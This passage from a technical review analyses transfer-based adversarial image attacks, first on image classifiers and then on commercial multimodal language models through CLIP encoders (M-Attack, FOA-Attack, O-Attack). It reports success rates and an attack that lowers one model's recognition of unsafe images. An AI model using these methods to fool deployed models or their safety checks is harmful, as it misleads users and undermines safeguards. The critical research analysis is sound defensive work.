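Adversarial training makes a model smoother because it penalises curvature. Where the model already fits a picture well, the gradient is close to zero, and the worst change of length $r$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma r^2$. Training the model to keep the loss low under such changes therefore reduces $\sigma$. In experiments with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, smoothness improved quickly at small $r$ and then levelled off, while gradient similarity to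 other models fell steadily as $r$ grew. Transfer should therefore rise at first, then decline once there is little smoothness left to gain.

The paper suggests that gradient similarity falls because adversarial training shifts the training data away from natural pictures. To test this, it examines other training methods that also alter the data or labels. Label smoothing trains the network to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct label, and CutMix pastes part of one picture into another and mixes their labels. Both lowered gradient similarity considerably.

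They also tried methods that smooth the model without changing the data. One adds the length of the input gradient to the training loss. Another, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), searches for weights at which the loss stays low even when they change slightly. The table gives targeted success rates (%) for PGD with cross-entropy at ε = 16.

| Training of the source model | CIFAR-10: VGG16 | CIFAR-10: DenseNet-121 | ImageNette: VGG16 | ImageNette: DenseNet-121 |
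|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.5 | 85.4 | 33.6 | 60.3 |
| Label smoothing, mildest | 16.7 | 23.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| CutMix, strongest | 3.9 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Adversarial training | 74.6 | 88.4 | 84.7 | 94.1 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 86.7 | 92.7 | 84.5 | 98.2 |
| SAM | 90.9 | 99.5 | 76.0 | 92.1 |
| SAM with a penalty on the logits' gradients | 97.5 | 99.9 | 88.7 | 99.3 |

Label smoothing is the clearest evidence that smoothness alone is not enough, because it made the models smoother and still ruined transfer. SAM produced less smooth models than the input-gradient penalty, but their gradients were more like those of networks trained in other ways. Attacks from the SAM models transferred better on CIFAR-10 but mostly worse on ImageNette. The best results in the table came from combining SAM with a penalty that directly smooths the model.

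These attacks used ordinary cross-entropy, without the logit loss or any hidden features. On one target, their success rate ranged from 3.9% to 97.5%, depending only on how the source model was trained. The dataset has only ten classes, so these rates are weak evidence about ImageNet.

### Using several source models

Ensembles can improve smoothness and gradient similarity together. Suppose the gradients of all models, including the target, have the same length and a cosine similarity of $c$ with one another. The average gradient of $N$ source models then has a cosine similarity with the target's gradient of

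$$\frac{c\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{1+(N-1)\,c}}$$

If $c$ is 0.1, this is 0.1 for one source model, 0.18 for four and 0.25 for sixteen. It can't exceed $\sqrt{c}$, or about 0.32, however many models the attacker adds. Averaging the losses also averages their second derivatives, so the combined loss is at least as smooth as a typical member's.

This fits the large gains that Liu et al. and Zhao et al. found with four source models. The gain is smaller if the source models resemble one another more than they resemble the target.

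The drawback, as Miller and Vosoughi point out, is that the attacker must train several different classifiers and run the attack on all of them. An attack called LGV requires less training. It starts from one trained network, continues training it at a high learning rate, and uses the weights collected along the way as an ensemble. However, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* reports that applying LGV to an already excellent source model can make transfer worse, presumably because the extra training undoes what made the model good.

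Springer and colleagues expected an ensemble of slightly robust models to work better still, but did not test one.

### Two studies that seem to disagree about robust sources

Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained models make better sources. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine untargeted attacks on a total of 181 models and found that defended models are much worse sources against ordinary targets. They also report that robustness to AutoAttack, a strong standard test, doesn't predict how well a defended CIFAR-10 model works as a source.

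The table shows how much the attacks reduced the targets' accuracy, in percentage points. The figures for Awad and colleagues come from subtracting accuracy under attack from accuracy on clean images. Those for Fenaux and colleagues are averages over all nine attacks, using a defended source model of median robustness.

| Source and target | Awad and colleagues, ImageNet | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
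|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to standard | 45 | 33 | 71 |
| Defended to standard | 52 | 8 | 21 |
| Standard to defended | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| Defended to defended | 51 | 4 | 9 |

Both studies find that defended sources do better against defended targets, as Springer and colleagues did. They disagree about standard targets.

The choice of dataset can't explain this, since Fenaux and colleagues got the same pattern on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. The choice of attack explains only part of it. Most of their stronger attacks succeeded much less often against standard targets when the source was defended. The exception was LGV, which caused errors on 91.89% of CIFAR-10 images with the median defended source and 98.43% with standard sources. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that LGV's extra training makes the defended source less robust. If so, the exception supports the view that the defended sources were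 too robust.

A more likely explanation is the size of the attack relative to the source model's robustness. Awad and colleagues trained their sources to resist changes of 2 levels and attacked them with changes of 16. Fenaux and colleagues used budgets of 4 levels on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10. The benchmark that supplied their defended models tests robustness at the same budgets. When a source largely resists changes of that size, the attacker can find few that fool it.

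The results in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* also suggest that the effect of adversarially training the source depends on the budget. On ImageNette, replacing a standard source with an adversarially trained one raised the untargeted success rate on MobileNetV2 from 7.6% to 15.3% at a budget of 4 levels, and from 49.3% to 97.5% at 16 levels. On CIFAR-10, the same replacement lowered success on DenseNet-121 from 70.7% to 65.3% at 4 levels and made no difference at 16.

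The amount of robustness alone can't settle the question, because Awad and colleagues' source models did not count as slightly robust in the sense used for ResNet50 above. A change of 2 levels per pixel value can have a Euclidean length of about 3, and at that length Springer and colleagues would have expected poor targeted transfer to standard networks. Untargeted attacks may tolerate more robustness in the source model, since they need only disrupt features that both models use. A direct test would run both studies' source models at both budgets.

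Awad and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of the same architectures, while Fenaux and colleagues used published models that differed in architecture and training method as well as robustness.

The AutoAttack finding addresses a separate question, whether robustness affects transfer among models that are already defended. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 such models, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used the ten as sources against other defended models. Correlations between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A linear correlation could also miss a pattern in which transfer rises and then falls with robustness.

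Robust sources are not always better, even in Awad and colleagues' results. Attacks made with an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.45%, while attacks made with an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reduced it to 11.95%. For attacks from EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7, accuracy fell to 14.35% with the ordinary source and 22.90% with the adversarially trained one. This fits the trade-off, because closely related networks probably already have similar gradients, and adversarial training makes those gradients less similar.

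An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended has to guess. Tests that use only standard sources can make a defence look much stronger than it is. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from a standard source added 4.61 points of error, while the best from a defended source added 17.19.

### Changing how gradients pass through the source model

An attacker who can't retrain the source model can still change how backpropagation works through it. Wang and colleagues turned their experiment with ResNet-18, in which dropping part of the gradient improved transfer to VGG19, into the Skip Gradient Method. Instead of dropping the gradient through a block's correction, the method multiplies it by a decay factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For a network with $L$ blocks, the gradient becomes

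$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_L}\;\prod_{i=0}^{L-1}\left(1+\gamma\,\frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i}\right)\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}$$

where $z_i$ is the output of block $i$ and $f_{i+1}$ is the next block's correction. Multiplying out the product gives one term for every route through the network. A route through $m$ corrections has a weight of $\gamma^m$, so with $\gamma = 0.5$ a route through three corrections counts an eighth as much as before. The method therefore favours short routes and takes no extra computation. Removing the corrections altogether would go too far, because the skip connections alone carry little information about how the network responds to the picture.

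Vision transformers have skip connections around both the attention layer and the small network that follows it, so the same decay applies to each. Wang and colleagues also extended the method to Inception networks, whose basic blocks have parallel routes of different lengths instead of skip connections. They report better transfer in almost all cases, including targeted attacks and ensembles.

Because the attack no longer follows the true gradient of the source model's loss, the bound based on gradient similarity doesn't apply to it directly. The method needs a network with routes of different lengths, which a plain VGG lacks.

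### Optimising the source model and the perturbation together

The most elaborate approach adjusts the source model's weights during the attack. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) introduces BMAT, which optimises the perturbation $\phi$, the source model's weights $\omega$ and the starting perturbation $\delta$. The inner problem is

$$\max_{\phi}\,\min_{\omega}\;\big[L(\phi,\omega)+\tau R(\omega)\big]$$

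where $L$ is the source model's loss on the perturbed picture, $R$ is its loss on the clean picture, and $\tau$ sets the weight of clean accuracy. At each step, the perturbation changes to raise the loss and the weights change to lower it. This amounts to a brief round of adversarial training on the pictures under attack. One backward pass supplies the gradients for both changes, and BMAT restores the original weights before each new batch.

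M3D and BMAT both train the source against the attack. M3D trains two networks to disagree about the altered pictures, while BMAT trains one network to resist them, which is closer to using a slightly robust source.

The outer problem is to find a good starting point, $\delta$. BMAT runs the inner steps from $\delta$, measures how much the resulting perturbation raises the loss on a second model, and adjusts $\delta$ accordingly. Tracing the effect of $\delta$ back through every inner step would take a lot of memory, so BMAT approximates that effect by solving a system of linear equations. An ordinary iterative attack then starts from the final $\delta$.

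The paper reports an average gain of 26.2% in success rate when BMAT supplies the starting point for 16 existing attacks on ten ImageNet models. The source model was ResNet-50, and the second model was Inception-v3, which most of the competing attacks did not use. Four of the ten targets are also Inception or Inception-ResNet networks. Some of the gain may therefore come from access to a second model related to four of the targets, and a fairer comparison would let every attack use both models.

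## Image-text encoders as source models

Nearly all the targets so far assign an image one label from a fixed list. A multimodal language model such as GPT-5.4 answers questions about a picture in sentences, so a targeted attack on it uses a second photograph in place of a target class. For example, the attacker might pick a photograph of a fire truck in a street and try to make the model describe the cat picture as if it were that photograph. The source models are usually the image encoders of CLIP, a family of image-text models that anyone can download.

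The simpler of these attacks are the clearest case of ignoring the source model's decision boundary, because neither side has a list of classes. One of the strongest also compares captions, which brings a boundary back.

### Matching a picture or a caption

Write $f(x)$ for the vector that the image encoder gives a picture $x$, and $g(c)$ for the vector that the text encoder gives a caption $c$. Both have length one, so their dot product is their cosine similarity. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), an early paper on attacking such models, proposed two objectives:

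$$\max_{x'}\; f(x')\cdot g(c_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{x'}\; f(x')\cdot f(x_t)$$

The attack that later papers call AttackVLM has two variants. One moves the perturbed picture $x'$ towards a caption $c_t$, such as "a fire truck in a street". The other moves it towards a target picture $x_t$, generated from the caption by a text-to-image model.

Under the grades defined earlier, the caption objective uses a class score without comparing it to other classes, and the picture objective is a feature-level attack, so neither depends on where a class boundary lies. The picture objective steers the image towards the features of one photograph, including its background and colours, instead of towards a class name.

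Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, report that the picture objective transferred better than the caption objective in the 2023 work. On the source model, the caption objective had brought the perturbed picture closer to the caption. Overfitting to the source model would produce this pattern, which fits the argument against class scores. But a picture also specifies far more than a sentence does, and that alone might explain the better transfer.

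### M-Attack and FOA-Attack

Li and colleagues' own attack, M-Attack, keeps the picture objective but changes the encoders' input. At each step it takes a random crop of the perturbed picture, enlarges it and moves its vector towards the target picture's, averaging over three CLIP encoders.

M-Attack was tested on 100 pictures at ε = 16. The target model described both the perturbed picture and the target picture, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counted as success. M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5. Each target picture also had several keywords written by hand, and only 13% of GPT-4o's descriptions matched all of them.

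Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, added a finer kind of matching. Besides one vector for the whole picture, these encoders produce a vector for each small patch. Their FOA-Attack groups the patches into a few clusters, with centres $u_a$ in the perturbed picture and $v_b$ in the target picture, and also minimises

$$\sum_{a,b}\pi_{ab}\,\big(1-\cos(u_a,v_b)\big)$$

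The weight $\pi_{ab}$ is the share of cluster $a$ that the attack pairs with cluster $b$. An optimal-transport algorithm sets the weights so that similar clusters mostly pair up, wherever they lie in the two pictures.

Jia and colleagues used 1,000 pictures and raised the threshold for success to 0.5. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was then 60.3%, below the original 95%, while FOA-Attack reached 75.1%. On Claude 3.5 the rates were 6.0% and 11.9%.

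Some of FOA-Attack's lead comes from repeating failed attacks with more clusters. On 100 pictures, it beat M-Attack on GPT-4o by 3 points with one attempt and by 8 points with two. If the attacker learns of the failure from the target model, which seems the natural reading, the second attempt depends on a hidden query.

The two papers also disagree about how well AttackVLM works. With the largest of the three CLIP encoders, Li and colleagues found that it succeeded on GPT-4o 2% of the time, while Jia and colleagues found 39.7%, despite their stricter threshold. Li's result suggests that matching whole pictures almost never works, whereas in Jia's, AttackVLM with a single encoder succeeds about two-thirds as often as M-Attack.

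### One Attack to Fool Them All

In September 2026, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, introduced O-Attack, which uses the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack and FOA-Attack. For each encoder and each of several random crops, it computes two scores:

$$r^v = f(x')\cdot f(x_t), \qquad r^t = f(x')\cdot\big(g(c_t)-g(c_s)\big)$$

Here $c_s$ is a caption of the original picture. The attack takes the image vectors from several late layers instead of only the last, and randomly switches off parts of the encoders as it runs. It then maximises

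$$\mu_v-\lambda_v\sigma_v^2+\alpha\,\big(\mu_t-\lambda_t\sigma_t^2\big)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each score over all encoders and crops, and the other symbols are fixed weights. If one perturbation scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two encoders and another scores 0.5 on both, the means are equal, but the variance penalty favours the second.

Nie and colleagues give a reason to expect this to help. If the target model behaves like a mixture of the source models in unknown proportions, its score is at least $\mu-\sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the source models' scores and $\kappa$ measures how uneven the proportions are. For a target that behaves exactly like one of three encoders, $\kappa$ is 2. Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 guarantee only 0.15, while scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 guarantee 0.44. A commercial model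 may not resemble any mixture of CLIP encoders, and Nie and colleagues don't claim that it does.

The tests used 1,000 pictures at ε = 16, with a threshold of 0.5 and the same kind of language-model judge. The table gives success rates (%) on six commercial models. M-Attack-V2 is a later version of M-Attack with more crops per step and a fourth encoder. MPCAttack adds encoders trained in other ways.

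| Target model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 35.0 | 46.5 | 43.5 | 77.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2 | 48.3 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6 | 50.1 | 79.6 | 66.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5 | 52.2 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 79.7 |
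| Average of the six | 39.7 | 46.2 | 69.2 | 69.7 | 81.4 |

The averages and the 60.0% that Nie and colleagues report for O-Attack with one encoder both agree with the individual rates. The averages cover only six of the ten commercial models tested, but the gap is nearly as large over all ten, where O-Attack averaged 77.1% and FOA-Attack 44.0%.

O-Attack's lead over the best rival is much less even, at 31 points on GPT-5.4 and between 3 and 6 points on each of the other five models. With a budget of ε = 8, O-Attack's average on the six models fell to 47.7%.

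### Objective, crops and source models

Nie and colleagues removed parts of O-Attack and measured the average success rate on the same six models.

| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| M-Attack, for comparison | 39.7 |
| O-Attack with only the mean-and-variance scoring | 59.8 |
| The same, with captions | 60.7 |
| The same, with captions and late image layers | 71.2 |
| Complete O-Attack, which also switches off parts of the encoders | 81.4 |
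| Complete O-Attack without captions | 64.2 |

The simplest version of the attack beats M-Attack by 20 points, about half the complete version's lead. It matches only the last layer's image vectors, but it scores several crops at each step, while M-Attack uses one.

Cropping strongly affects transfer in these attacks. When Li and colleagues matched whole pictures, they got the highest similarity on the source models but the worst transfer. Cropping the perturbed picture improved transfer, while cropping the target picture had little effect. Rotating or shifting the picture also worked fairly well, but changing its colours didn't. In O-Attack, using ten crops per step instead of three raised the average from 71.7% to 81.4%. The picture objective was the same with and without crops, so its lack of a class boundary can't explain these gains. They resemble the gains that random resizing gave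 class-score attacks on ImageNet.

The number of source models has a comparable effect. O-Attack averaged 60.0% with one encoder, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four. Li and colleagues report that M-Attack's success fell by 40% without its ensemble. Randomly switching off parts of an encoder also gives the attack slightly different source models at each step, so the last 10 points in O-Attack's ablation may be partly an ensemble effect. That gain also depended on the schedule for switching parts off, as three other schedules gave between 72.7% and 75.8%, only slightly more than the 71.2% with every part left on.

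Nie and colleagues attribute O-Attack's success mainly to its use of late layers and captions, because O-Attack with one encoder beat FOA-Attack with three. But the one-encoder version kept O-Attack's other components, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. M-Attack-V2 matches only the last layer's image vectors and still averaged 69.2%, so the choice of layer can't have been the main limit on M-Attack.

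They also argue that matching at the last layer "implicitly ties the perturbation to the surrogate model's decision boundary". They don't test this, and it is unclear which boundary they mean when the goal is a picture. O-Attack's own caption score compares two captions and has an obvious boundary between them, so O-Attack is partly a comparison-based class-score attack.

Removing the captions lowered the complete attack's success rate by 17 points, so comparing captions seems to help transfer in this case. The ablation removed both the pull towards the target caption and the push away from the original one, so it can't show which of them mattered. Captions added less than a point to the simplest version of the attack. The reduced versions have whole-number rates on each model, which suggests a sample of about 100 pictures, too few to draw much from a difference that small.

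### Shared encoders and shared data

Many multimodal models use CLIP or a similar model as their image encoder. An attack that matches CLIP vectors may therefore succeed because the target turns images into similar vectors, whether or not avoiding the source model's decision boundary helps.

The AttackVLM results of Jia and colleagues support this. With the same objective, success on GPT-4o ranged from 5.3% to 39.7% depending on which of three CLIP encoders was the source. The encoder with the coarsest patches was the worst choice against GPT-4o but the best against Claude 3.5, where it reached 4.8% and the other two reached at most 0.3%. If these attacks transferred because the encoders lack a class boundary, the choice of encoder should matter less, and the best choice should depend less on the target.

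Results on open models are consistent with this. O-Attack succeeded 95.5% of the time on LLaVA 1.6, which uses a CLIP image encoder, and 49.2% on Seed 2.0, the hardest of the 24 models tested. FOA-Attack's rates on the same two models were 77.6% and 16.3%. However, these models differ in many other ways, and nobody outside the companies knows which encoders the commercial ones use.

Nie and colleagues used CKA to compare late layers of CLIP with those of LLaVA 1.6 and InternVL 3.5, another open model. For one pair, similarity was higher before the last layer than at it, which is part of their case for using several layers. But CKA predicted transfer poorly between image classifiers, and they couldn't measure it on the commercial models. (The proof that attacks on a network's activations fail to transfer doesn't apply here either, because all these attacks change the picture.)

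*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extends FOA-Attack by giving less weight to clusters without a good counterpart. Two of its five source models aren't CLIP encoders, and one of those, DINOv2, was trained on images alone. The paper also proves that pairing clusters by optimal transport beats pairing them all equally, at least for one small step. The proof shows how an attack can exploit shared features, but it assumes that the pairs which match on the source model are also the pairs whose alignment helps on the target.

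Shared training data is even harder to rule out. M-Attack, FOA-Attack and O-Attack all start from pictures in a 2017 competition set, and FOA-Attack and O-Attack take their target pictures from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. CLIP was trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures, and the commercial models were probably trained on many similar ones. These tests therefore can't show whether the attacks would work as well on other kinds of pictures, such as X-rays.

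Researchers could test the role of the decision boundary directly by comparing the image objective with cross-entropy over a list of captions, keeping the encoder, crops and budget fixed. Training two encoders of the same design on separate sets of captioned images would help show how much shared data matters. Attacks based on class scores can transfer to image-text encoders, since targeted attacks made with slightly robust ImageNet classifiers also worked on CLIP.

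### Judges, changing targets and defences

All the main success rates depend on a language model's rating. Nie and colleagues told their model to ignore minor details, and on their scale a score just above 0.5 means the same subject with details missing. Some perturbed pictures led to descriptions that mixed the original and target scenes. For example, when the original showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field, several models described sheep in a red truck or trailer. At the strictest thresholds, both O-Attack and FOA-Attack almost always failed.

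*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) uses ALBEF, an older image-text model, as the source model for attacks on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. It counts an attack as successful when the CLIP similarity between image and text falls. This goal is untargeted, so the paper's success rates aren't comparable with O-Attack's.

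Commercial targets also change quickly, and newer versions aren't always harder to fool. FOA-Attack's success rate fell from 75.1% on GPT-4o in 2025 to 35.0% on GPT-5.4 in Nie and colleagues' tests, but rose from 11.9% on Claude 3.5 to 50.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The threshold, budget and source encoders were the same, though the image pairs and the judge's instructions may have differed. Nie and colleagues also call one target Grok 4.3 in their results but Grok 4.1 Fast in their list of models, so it's unclear which version they tested.

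O-Attack also affects tasks other than image description. On questions about pictures, it cut the average accuracy of six commercial models from 60.7% to 16.1%. On a benchmark of unsafe images, it cut the share that GPT-5.5 recognised as unsafe from 76.3% to 9.1%. In both cases the models fail by misreading the picture. Transfer may be much harder for other goals, such as overriding a model's safety training. Nie and colleagues cite a 2025 paper that reports failed attempts to find images that do this and also work on other models.

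Letting the target reason for longer has not worked as a defence. In Jia and colleagues' tests on 100 images, FOA-Attack succeeded 81% of the time on both GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning doesn't help because it happens only in text, and paired reasoning and non-reasoning models probably share the components that process the image.

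Nie and colleagues didn't test defences that alter the picture before it reaches the model. Slight changes in brightness or colour probably wouldn't be enough, since the 2026 successor to FOA-Attack optimises its perturbations to survive them. Detection may be more promising. Li and colleagues found that when older attacks failed, about 20% of the replies described the picture in vague terms such as "blurry" or "abstract", and some models described O-Attack's pictures as surreal or digitally edited. A system could treat such remarks as a warning, though the strongest attacks may prompt fewer of them.
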